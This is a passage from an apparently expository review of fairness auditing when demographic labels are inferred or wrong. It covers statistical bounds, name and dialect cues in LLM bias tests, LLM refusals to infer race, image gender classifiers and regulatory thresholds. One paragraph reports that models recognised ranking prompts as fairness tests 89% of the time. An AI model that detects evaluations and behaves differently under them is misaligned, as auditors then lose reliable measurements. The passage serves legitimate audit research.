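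A larger sample would not narrow this range. Kallus and colleagues prove that it shrinks to a single value if surname and address perfectly predict either group or outcome. For a false negative rate, the auditor applies the same reasoning to the true outcome and the model's decision together. With three or more groups, the result is a set of combinations, because approvals assigned to one group cannot also be assigned to another.

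The researchers tested the method on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race from county, income or both. Every range contained the true disparity, but all were wide and included zero. Adding income to county hardly helped. The researchers also assumed that the relationship between race and approval is similar for people with similar incomes, but this narrowed the income-based range only slightly. Surnames would probably have narrowed the ranges, but the public data didn't include them. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race well and the ranges were narrow.

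### Narrower bounds from a small labelled sample

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, narrow the range by using a small sample of people whose true group is known. They calculate the weighted estimate and a linear estimate from the whole dataset. The linear estimate is the slope from a regression of the outcome on the probability of belonging to the group. It extrapolates from people who probably belong to the group and people who probably don't.

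With *D* as the true disparity, *B* as true membership (1 or 0), *b* as its estimated probability and *f* as the outcome, they prove that in a large sample:

weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*f*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

linear estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*f*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The covariance in the weighted formula is positive if members of the group have higher outcomes than non-members with the same probability of membership. The covariance in the linear formula is positive if, within each true group, people with a higher probability of membership have higher outcomes. If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, so the true disparity lies between them. If both are negative, the true disparity still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is the higher one. If the signs differ, the estimates are either both too high or both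 too low, and the true disparity lies outside the range between them.

The town illustrates each case. All disparities in the table are A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| Richer area, approval of A and B | Poorer area, approval of A and B | True disparity | Weighted | Linear | All values the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 40 | 40 | 250 | 40 |
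| 70% and 80% | 20% and 30% | 10 | 18.4 | 115 | −14 to 94 |
| 80% and 70% | 30% and 20% | 30 | 21.6 | 135 | −6 to 86 |
| 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 20 | 3.2 | 20 | −52 to 68 |

In the second row, B does better than A within each area, but both groups do better in the area where A predominates. The covariances have opposite signs, and both estimates are too high. In the third row, both covariances are positive, and the true value lies between the two estimates. The linear estimate of 135 points is impossible, but the auditor can replace it with the largest value consistent with the data, which gives a range of 21.6 to 86 points.

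The auditor uses the labelled sample to check the signs. Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict who voted in the 2016 US election, in six southern states where voters report their race. For each state they used 150,000 people and treated race as known for only 1,500. They compared Black voters with everyone else on selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates.

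The bounds from the labelled sample and those from the method of Kallus and colleagues contained the true disparity in every test, allowing for sampling error. The bounds from the labelled sample were 3.8 times narrower on average and nearly always showed which group was worse off. Those from the Kallus method typically ran from −50 to 50 points.

A sample of 1,500 would contain about 15 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few to establish the sign of either covariance. People who volunteer their race may also differ from those who don't. Like the weighted estimate, the formulas require probabilities that are correct for the people in the denominator.

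### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic bias analysis | Recorded or inferred labels | Distributions for the error rates, and how the rates for different outcomes are related |
| Wastvedt and colleagues' analysis | Group probabilities | Ranges for ε and ε′, and the group's share of the denominator |
| Kallus and colleagues' bounds | Group probabilities | The probabilities are right for the audited people |
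| Elzayn and colleagues' bounds | Group probabilities and a small labelled sample | The probabilities are right, the sample is representative, and both covariances have the same sign |

An auditor who can't defend a particular range of error rates can instead work out what errors would remove the disparity. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues call this a tipping-point analysis. In the example of 10,000 sick patients, if the model treated both groups equally, nondifferential error could not create the measured gap of 15.3 points. With a specificity of 0.98, differential error could create it only if the records were about three times as likely to identify a missed member of B as a found one. If B instead has 1,000 sick patients and the label's sensitivity is 0.70 for both missed and found patients, the records would have to put 13% of A's missed patients in B but only 0.5% of its found ones. The auditor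 can then ask the hospital whether anything in the way it records race could produce such a difference.

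## Names, cues and image classifiers in tests of generative models

Tests of chatbots and image generators use group labels in three ways, and a wrong label means something different in each.

| Use of the label | The label is wrong if |
|---|---|
| Cue in a test prompt, such as a name | the model does not take the cue to signal the intended group |
| Group inferred for a real user | the user would name a different group |
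| Group assigned to a person in a generated image | people looking at the image would see a different group |

Real users can say which group they belong to, but the applicant in a test prompt doesn't exist, so the useful reference for the label is the group the model infers. The person in a generated image doesn't exist either. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that such a person has a perceived gender but no gender identity, so a classifier's mistake doesn't misgender anyone.

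### Names as assigned treatments

A tester who submits the same job application under the names Connor and DeShawn knows which name went into each prompt, but not which race the model inferred. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some participants in a trial don't take the drug assigned to them. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) applies the categories used for such trials to studies of discrimination. It classifies each pairing of a decision-maker and a file by the race the decision-maker would infer from each name.

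| Type of case | Race inferred from "DeShawn" | Race inferred from "Connor" |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Black | White |
| Always-taker | Black | Black |
| Never-taker | White | White |
| Defier | White | Black |

Changing the name changes perceived race in the intended direction only for compliers, so Leavitt defines the effect of perceived race only for them.

Suppose a model recommends an interview for 60% of applications with White names and 57% of the same applications with Black names. It infers that the applicant is Black in 30% of the applications with Black names and in none of those with White names. If names influence the model only through perceived race, the 3-point gap comes entirely from that 30%, so the gap among those applications is 3 / 0.30, or 10 points. Wrong records shrink a gap in the same way, with the name here acting as the recorded group and perceived race as the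 true group. The 10-point gap is multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.30 + 1.00 − 1 = 0.30.

A tester can run the same application under both names and ask the model each time which race it infers. This identifies the compliers directly, provided that the model's answer reflects what it uses when it makes the decision. A medical researcher cannot do the same, because they can never observe what a participant would have done under the other assignment.

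The analogy fails because a name can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race. The trial calculation assumes that being assigned a drug has no effect on people who don't take it, but a name can affect the decision even when the model infers no race from it. Suppose that in the example, the Black names suggest a poorer background in the other 70% of applications and lower the interview rate there by 2 points. That accounts for 1.4 of the 3 points. The remaining 1.6 points imply a gap of 5.3 points among the compliers, not 10. Even that gap may partly reflect class, because a name can change perceived class and perceived race together.

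A name can signal class and neighbourhood as well as race, and whether this is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to measure. One definition of the effect of race compares a Black and a White applicant who are alike in every other way. Another lets class and neighbourhood differ between them as they do between the groups, on the view that such associations are part of what a racial category is. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found a preference for Hispanic candidates under the second definition but not the first. A tester who uses names as the cue cannot choose between the definitions, because the model's own associations determine what changes along with race.

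A tester who wants to isolate race can state the applicant's address and schooling, so that the model is less likely to infer them from the name. For a hiring tool, however, the combined effect of race and perceived class may be what matters, because an applicant called DeShawn loses the interview whether the model responded to race or to a social class it inferred from the name.

### Four cues for the same group

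Testers can signal race in many ways, but usually pick one. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They stated the user's race outright, gave a first name, added an earlier conversation with someone of that race, or rewrote the request in African American English. They sent the requests to LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The right answer never depended on race, so they counted any difference between the responses to Black and White users as bias.

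The kind of cue affected the model's answers more than the race it signalled. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers compared with the same request without a cue. The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the researchers used the same kind of cue for both. When they used different kinds of cue for the same race, the correlation was about 0.66.

The study covers three models and three subjects, for a total of nine audits. In eight of them, at least one cue showed Black users doing better than White users and another showed them doing worse, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same happened for gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32% of the time. The majority may be wrong, but an auditor with a single cue would not know that the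 cues disagreed.

Tonneau and colleagues then asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts and allowed them to answer "Unknown". The table shows how often the models inferred that the user was Black when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue for a Black user | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
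| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo2-7B recognised 65.1% of the outright statements of race and inferred that the user was White from nearly all the other cues. It never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, so in trial terms no dialect prompt was a complier. Dialect still changed its answers more than any other model's. Average outcomes were 4% and 8% higher than for standard English in two subjects and 8% lower in the third. These effects can't be divided by the share of compliers, because that share is zero. The model must have reacted to something else in the wording, possibly the dialect prompts' lower reading level.

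The race a model inferred generally predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to suggest. When GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black rather than White, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher. The intended race made a difference of $238, which was not statistically significant. But the tester assigns only the cue, and the cues that most often lead a model to infer "Black" may also differ from the others in wording or in the social class they suggest. The $1,239 difference therefore may not be purely an effect of perceived race.

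### Recognising a name and acting on it

In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, four models identified the intended race of every name in every rating. Tonneau and colleagues used different models, and they asked about the person behind a whole request for advice, whereas *AgentFairBench* asked what a name suggests. A check on the names alone shows that a model can connect them with race, but not that it does so while answering a request. In the same ratings, no model ever rated a White name as lower in status, which shows how closely race and class are tied in such names.

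Some audits use names without checking which gender or origin they suggest. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models judge start-up founders, used 36 ChatGPT-generated names from six groups, including Kurds and Roma, and neither human raters nor prediction tools checked them. If another model doesn't recognise the Roma names as Roma, the audit may find no disparity for Roma founders even if the model would rate them lower when told their origin.

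Even when a model recognizes the group a name suggests, the name may not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. When asked to divide 100 points of probability among levels of social status, Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the surname made practically no difference. Across the eight models, the strength of the association between surname and status did not reliably predict the effect on decisions, though that is too few models to rule out a link.

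That study provided explicit evidence about each candidate, which leaves less room for a surname to affect the decision. A vaguer task might give a different result. Still, the study shows that a null result in a name audit has at least two possible explanations: the model may not have inferred the group from the name, or it may have inferred the group without acting on it. These explanations have different implications for users who state their race outright.

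### Rating, deciding and ranking

The format of the question can also change an audit's result. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 40 full names. The models scored each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed.

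The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and another group was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the one-at-a-time hiring ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the advantage in the aid study. In the hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. In the lending and triage rankings, they could not rule out penalties as large as those in the aid study.

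Asking models to rank identical applications under four different names produced no information, because the models tied the applicants every time and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applicants of varying quality. Each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list, so no single prompt looked like a test.

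The audit's own design produced effects as large as those of race. Applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest group effect in the rankings, although that difference could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points because Black and White names in that part of the test had been attached to different applications. On applications that both groups shared, the effect was 0.01 points.

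Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure which race the models inferred, and they acknowledge that the effects could be small because the models recognized the names poorly. If the models inferred the intended race in a third of the prompts, perceived race could have an effect of up to about 0.16 places, even with the effect of a name limited to 0.052 places. This calculation again assumes that names matter only through race.

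Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared names with explicit statements of race. They expected names to reveal a bias that models suppress when a prompt states race. Their larger test covered 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of its 1,386 comparisons, with either cue, was significant after correction. The evidence against bias is stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions. The smaller of their two tests could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

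One study used two names for each combination of race and sex, so that the effect of one unusual name would not be mistaken for a group difference. It also repeated unchanged prompts to measure how often a model's answer varies by chance. It cites another study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of such repeats, and in 17.9% of those about controlled drugs. So if changing the patient's name altered 15% of the agent's opioid decisions, that would not by itself be evidence of bias.

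### From test names to real users

OpenAI ran an early large test of names in real conversations, described in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. The researchers replayed the first message of real chats under names typical of different genders and races, and used a language model to compare the answers. Across all requests, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers reinforced a harmful gender stereotype. The rate was highest, at more than 2%, when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, for a story. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers. Human raters agreed well with the language model's judgements about gender stereotypes but less well with those about race, so the racial results are less certain.

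The study used real users' messages but assigned the names, so it measured how ChatGPT reacts to a stored name, not how well it serves Black or female users. Eloundou and colleagues point out that changing the name misses any bias that comes from differences in what groups write about and how they write. Measuring how well a chatbot serves a group requires knowing or inferring which real users belong to it, and a wrong label then puts a user's experience into the wrong group's average.

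### When a model refuses to label a name

Researchers have started using language models to infer race and gender from names because the models seem more accurate than older tools. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested this on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where the voter register records self-reported race. They compared three fairly small language models with older tools, including BISG, which infers race from surname and address, and pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files. The table covers the 17,998 voters who reported one of the four groups that the tools can assign.

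| Tool | Voters labelled | Correct, among those labelled | Correct, among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| BISG with census tracts | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Surname alone | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |

Claude Haiku looks the most accurate because it refused or answered "Unknown" for half of the voters, who tended to have names that were harder to classify. Among the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%. When pyethnicity labelled only the half of voters it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

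Haiku left 75% of Black voters without a label, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. An analyst who counted its labels would conclude that 9.7% of the sample was Black, when the true figure was 25%. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were also older, averaging 55.0 years compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. Pipal and colleagues suggest that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, though they could not test this.

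The next table shows how this affects two comparisons. The registration gap is the share of Black voters registered as Democrats minus the share of White voters. The age gap is the average age of White voters minus that of Black voters.

| Source of the group labels | Registration gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Claude Haiku | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
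| Claude Haiku, with pyethnicity where Haiku gave no label | 26.7 points | 4.2 years |
| pyethnicity | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| BISG probabilities as weights | 22.2 points | 1.0 years |
| BISG probabilities with BIRDiE | 54.9 points | 3.8 years |

Haiku's labels more than doubled the measured age gap. To find out why, Pipal and colleagues recalculated the gap from voters' own answers, but only for the voters Haiku had labelled. The gap was still 4.4 years too large even though every label was now correct, so most of the 6-year error came from leaving out the voters Haiku had not labelled. Weighting the labelled voters to restore the correct racial mix would not help, because the labelled Black voters would still be too young on average. If a chatbot served older people worse, an auditor using these labels would overestimate how well it served Black users.

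Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity nearly removed the error in the age gap but increased the error in the registration gap. This restored the missing voters to the data, but pyethnicity mislabelled some whose names were hard to classify, and mislabelled voters make the two groups' averages more alike.

BIRDiE, which uses surname as an instrument, came closest to the gap in party registration. It started from the same BISG probabilities that missed more than half of the gap when used as weights. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome within a racial group and area. This is plausible for party registration, and the researchers found no sign of a violation. BISG labelled more individuals correctly when the language models' answers were added, but the researchers could not show that this improved BIRDiE's estimates.

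An auditor can't easily remove refusals by changing the request. In a trial with 200 voters, telling Haiku that the results were for aggregate research raised the share it labelled from 50% to 82%, but the accuracy of its labels fell from 80% to 61%. When asked for "ethnic or cultural background", Haiku labelled only 1% of the voters. Adding the voter's county gave Haiku more information but reduced the number of people it labelled, perhaps because the request looked more like a question about an identifiable person.

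The names themselves also limit how accurate any tool can be. In a sample of 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, many of them used by both men and women, a tool that always chose the more common gender for each name would be right for 79.7% of people on average. Haiku declined to label 92% of these names.

### Counting women in generated images

To audit an image generator, a tester typically asks for pictures of "a CEO" or "a nurse" and uses a classifier to count the men and women. Each woman misclassified as a man lowers the measured share of women, and each man misclassified as a woman raises it.

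Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, checked classifiers against human labels on thousands of generated faces. For StyleGAN2, a face generator, they used a classifier that correctly labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men. For Stable Diffusion, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which correctly labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. They then corrected the measured shares of women and men with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which they call by another name.

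| Images | Share of women, by human labels | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "one person" | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

The errors are small, but they can exceed the improvements that researchers report. A 2020 paper reported that its method made an image generator 2.35% fairer in its balance of men and women. It measured this with the same type of classifier that misstated StyleGAN2's share of women by 5% of its value.

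The size of the error also depends on the true share of women. CLIP mistakes few men for women, but when four-fifths of the pictures show men, those few noticeably raise the count of women. A classifier that recognises 98.8% of men but only 81.4% of women more often mistakes women for men. It would measure a 5% share of women as 5.2%, but a 50% share as 41.3%. It would therefore be accurate for occupations that the generator depicts as nearly all male but would make balanced ones look biased toward men.

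Those recognition rates are for the gender-bias detector MiVOLO. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with six other detectors on 6,000 images. Three generators each produced 20 images for each of 100 prompts, and two people labelled every image. About 12% of the images showed no face, several people, or nobody, and a good detector should leave these out.

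For each prompt, the bias score is the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women, divided by their total. A score of 0 means equal numbers, and 1 means that every image shows the same gender. The last three columns give the error in each generator's average score, as a percentage of the score from human labels.

| Detector | Clear images kept | Men recognised | Women recognised | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike |
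|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 97.5% | 90.2% | −8.8% | −4.0% | −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% | +9.0% | +8.8% | +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 96.5% | 37.4% | +8.1% | +4.7% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 98.8% | 88.3% | +5.9% | +3.4% | +4.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 98.1% | 77.1% | +2.1% | no result | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 98.8% | 81.4% | +0.9% | −1.9% | −2.9% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | +1.5% | −0.6% | −5.6% |

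CLIP-Prob has the highest accuracy and the largest error, for much the same reason as Claude Haiku. It drops every image where CLIP's confidence in the gender is below 90%, which removes four-fifths of the clear ones. Part of the overstatement comes from having fewer images to score. If a generator is equally likely to draw a man or a woman, 20 images will rarely split exactly in half, and the average score is about 0.18. With only four images left, the average score for the same generator is 0.38.

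A classifier can also estimate a generator's overall score accurately while making large errors on individual prompts. MiVOLO came closest to the true overall score for Stable Diffusion XL, but its scores for individual prompts were off by an average of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.09 for FairFace. An auditor studying how a generator depicts lawyers needs an accurate score for that prompt. Lyu and colleagues got the best results overall by using a face detector to remove unclear images and then CLIP to classify the rest, which brought the average scores within 1.3% of the human scores.

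### Errors that vary between images

Correcting with one recognition rate for women and one for men works only if those rates apply to every image. In an invented example, a generator draws 100 firefighters and 100 nurses. Among the helmeted firefighters, the classifier recognises only 60% of the women but 99% of the men. Among the nurses, it recognises 98% of the women but only 80% of the men. The auditor corrects with the averages over all 200 images, which are 87.6% for women and 94.8% for men.

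| | True share of women | Measured | Corrected with the average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 30% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| Nurses | 80% | 82.4% | 93.6% |
| Both together | 55% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

The correction gives the right total but makes the estimates for both occupations less accurate. The true gap between the occupations is 50 points, the measured gap is 64, and the corrected gap is 77. The classifier exaggerates the stereotype because it relies partly on the job to classify gender, and the correction exaggerates it further.

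An auditor can test whether a model infers gender from a picture's setting by using pictures that contain no other clue to gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes a suitable set, with faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupational settings and a human check that nothing else reveals their gender. If a model calls the figure in a fire station a man and the one in a flower shop a woman, it is using the setting. Running the same test without any image shows which gender the model defaults to.

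Recognition rates also vary from one set of images to another. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested FairFace on 1,832 generated faces with known labels and found it more than 99% accurate on gender. In the images that Lyu and colleagues used, it recognised only 88% of women. An auditor who used the recognition rates from one set to correct results from the other would get the wrong answer. The 2026 test also found close agreement between three classifiers, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because classifiers can make the same mistakes.

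Small checks reveal little about how a classifier's accuracy varies. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used a classifier called DeepFace to label 8,100 images, and one of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed with 48. That is consistent with an accuracy of about 87% to 99%. If the sample resembled the full set, it included only about 12 images labelled as women, spread over many occupations. The main finding is still secure, because DeepFace labelled 76% of the people as men, and if the true share were half, it would have had to mistake more than half of the women for men. Results for single occupations are less secure, particularly because the researchers note that accuracy varies with skin tone and image style.

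Human labels are the usual reference, but people also disagree. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) had four annotators label generated images independently. Their agreement was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When viewers disagree about what an image shows, no single label is correct, and an auditor can report the split instead of choosing one label.

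To correct the classifier's results for each occupation, the auditor needs human labels for each occupation. But with 100 labelled images of firefighters, the auditor can estimate the share of women among the generated firefighters to within about 10 percentage points without a classifier. A classifier is useful only if the auditor needs more precision than that and its recognition rates were measured on images of the same kind.

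## Approving or repairing a model on wrong labels

An audit often ends in a decision to approve, reject or repair a model, and a regulator may set the limit for that decision in advance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, the 2023 test for life insurers that relies on inferred race, would have insurers compare how often they turned down Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with how often they turned down White ones. A difference below five percentage points, or one that is not statistically significant, would end the inquiry.

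### Passing and failing by mistake

Suppose two insurers each have 10,000 applicants, 1,000 in group B and 9,000 in group A. The first denies cover to 16% of B and 10% of A, a disparity of 6 percentage points. The second denies cover to 10% of each group.

| Applicants | First insurer: number | First insurer: labelled B | Second insurer: number | Second insurer: labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
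| In B, denied | 160 | 112 | 100 | 70 |
| In B, approved | 840 | 588 | 900 | 630 |
| In A, denied | 900 | 18 | 900 | 72 |
| In A, approved | 8,100 | 162 | 8,100 | 162 |
| Measured disparity | | 4.6 points | | 5.7 points |

The first insurer passes when it should fail. Its label has the same sensitivity (0.70) and specificity (0.98) whatever the decision, so the errors shrink the measured disparity. With this label, the true disparity would have to reach about 6.6 points for the measured one to reach 5. Even with correct labels, about 20% of insurers like this one would measure a disparity below the limit by chance, compared with about 63% with these labels.

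The second insurer treats the groups equally but fails the audit. The inference mislabels 8% of denied applicants from group A as members of B, but only 2% of approved applicants from A. This could happen if the insurer denied applicants from A more often in neighbourhoods where many members of B live.

Colorado's draft does not specify how insurers should turn probabilities of race into the yes-or-no labels that its regression needs. Chen and colleagues found that this choice changed the disparities they measured in mortgage data. The draft has only four groups, so insurers would have to place Native American applicants in another group or leave them out. It does not require insurers to check the labels against applicants' own answers.

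An insurer that exceeds the limit would have to find the cause. It would model its decisions twice, once with inferred race and once without, and compare the coefficients of each external variable, such as a credit score. Any variable whose coefficient differed would count as unfairly discriminatory. The draft sets no minimum size for the difference, and adding a related variable to a regression nearly always changes the other coefficients a little, so almost every external variable could fail the test. Inferred race also depends on address, so the coefficient for a variable such as home ownership might change because of where people live rather than their race.

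### Equalising the recorded groups

A company can also adjust its model until the recorded groups have equal results, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. The earlier model misses 30% of B's sick patients and 10% of A's, or 25.9% and 10.7% according to the records. Suppose the hospital lowers the cut-off for patients recorded in B until the model misses 10.7% of them too, and the new cut-off catches the same share of previously missed patients in both true groups.

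| Sick patients | Number | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In B, recorded in B | 700 | 210 | 86 |
| In A, recorded in B | 180 | 18 | 7 |
| In B, recorded in A | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| In A, recorded in A | 8,820 | 882 | 882 |

The measured disparity is now zero, but the model still misses 17.6% of B's patients and 9.9% of A's. The repair helped B overall but did nothing for the 300 members of B who are recorded in A. Repeating the audit with the same labels would not reveal the remaining gap, because the model's decisions now depend on the recorded group, so the label error has become differential.

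The same repair can create a disparity. The second insurer denies 10% of A and 10% of B. If it relaxed its standards for applicants labelled B until the labelled groups had equal denial rates, it would deny 9.7% of A and 7.4% of B.

Equalising recorded groups is safer when the repaired model does not use the recorded label and its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. With two groups, the measured disparity is then a fixed fraction of the true one, so they reach zero together. A company that tolerates a small true disparity can set a stricter limit on the measured one, as Lamy and colleagues proposed. In the hospital example, keeping the true disparity within 5 points would mean keeping the measured disparity within 3.8 points.

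### How unequal the true groups can remain

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, derived a limit that holds even when label errors depend on the model's mistakes. For an error rate, it amounts to:

true rate for a group ≤ recorded rate for the group + γ

Here γ is at least the total variation distance between the group's true members and its recorded members, which is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. If the records list the right number of people in the group, γ can be the share of true members recorded elsewhere, which equals 1 minus the label's sensitivity.

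To see why, suppose the true and recorded groups each have 1,000 people and share 700 of them. Their error rates can differ only because of the 300 people in each group who are not in the other. In the worst case, the model is wrong about all 300 true members missing from the records and none of the 300 people recorded by mistake, which makes the true error rate 30 percentage points higher than the recorded one. Wang and colleagues prove that this limit is tight, so an auditor needs more information to get a smaller one.

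When the lists have different lengths, the same reasoning gives a γ of 1 minus the number of correctly recorded members divided by the length of the longer list. For the repaired hospital model, γ is 1 − 700/1,000, or 30 points, so B's true miss rate could be as high as 40.7%, though it is actually 17.6%. In the earlier example with only 100 sick patients in B, the records listed 268, of whom 70 belonged there. This gives a limit of 1 − 70/268, or 74 points, which rules out very little, whereas sensitivity alone would have suggested a limit of 30 points.

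Wang and colleagues also offer two ways to train a model to meet a fairness limit for the true groups. One, distributionally robust optimisation, requires the model to meet the limit for every population within a distance γ of the recorded group. In the hospital example, the model would have to pass even if someone replaced 30% of the patients recorded in B with the patients it served worst. This gives a guarantee but usually lowers accuracy, because the requirement is stricter than passing on the recorded group alone.

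Their other method uses a small dataset with both true and recorded groups to estimate how likely people with each label are to belong to each true group. Much like the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, it then considers every split of the true members between outcomes that is consistent with those probabilities, and it trains the model to pass in the worst case. Because it uses the direction of the label errors as well as their size, it is less likely to be overcautious. In two case studies, models trained with either method met the fairness criteria for the true groups on average, while models trained on the recorded groups did not. The guarantees depend on the error rates supplied, so the company still needs a good validation sample.

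In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) compared 14 methods, including both from Wang and colleagues, on four datasets while adding errors to people's recorded sex. Four methods performed consistently well: two that assume correct labels, one that allows for wrong labels, and one that uses no labels. The best method varied by dataset, so a company could not assume that a method designed for wrong labels would outperform one that assumes correct labels.

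The fairness score in that comparison averages the signed gaps in false positive and true positive rates, so opposite gaps cancel. A model with a false positive rate 10 points higher for women and a true positive rate 10 points lower would score as perfectly fair. The comparison also covered only two groups, so it did not test the mixing that can widen a disparity among three.

A newer approach penalises a model during training when some groups have a higher risk of misclassification than others. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) describes the resulting classifier as robust to corrupted data. The penalty still compares the labelled groups, so equal risks across them do not necessarily mean equal risks across the true groups.

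### What an audit with missing labels should report

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested whether missing labels change which repair an audit recommends. The audits compared ordinary training with four repairs for models that predict outcomes such as income and employment from US survey data. Tomar hid race and sex labels while training and repairing the models, but used the full labels to judge the results and choose the best method.

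| What changed | Audits that recommended a different method |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden, audit rerun | 53.8% |
| 80% of labels kept, at random | 20.1% |
| 10% of labels kept, at random | 42.2% |
| 10% kept for the majority group, 2.5% for all others | 44.6% |
| No labels kept | 60.2% |

Losing labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the audit with every label present did. Tomar acknowledges that the reruns exaggerate how much chance alone affects the recommendation, because they also drew new samples of the data. The recommendation changed only slightly more often when labels were lost unevenly than when they were lost at random, and the uneven audits also had fewer labels in total, which could explain the difference.

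The figure for no labels is misleading because, without labels, ordinary training and two of the repairs produced identical models. The audit chose between them alphabetically and counted each change of name as a new recommendation. Treating identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

These results do not show that an audit can do without good labels. Tomar judged each model with complete labels, but an auditor with missing labels usually lacks them at that stage too. In addition, none of the labels in Tomar's tests were wrong.

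Using separate cut-offs to equalise error rates reduced the gap between groups defined by race and sex by 8.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. Tomar calls this levelling down. An audit that reported only the smaller gap would present the change as an improvement.

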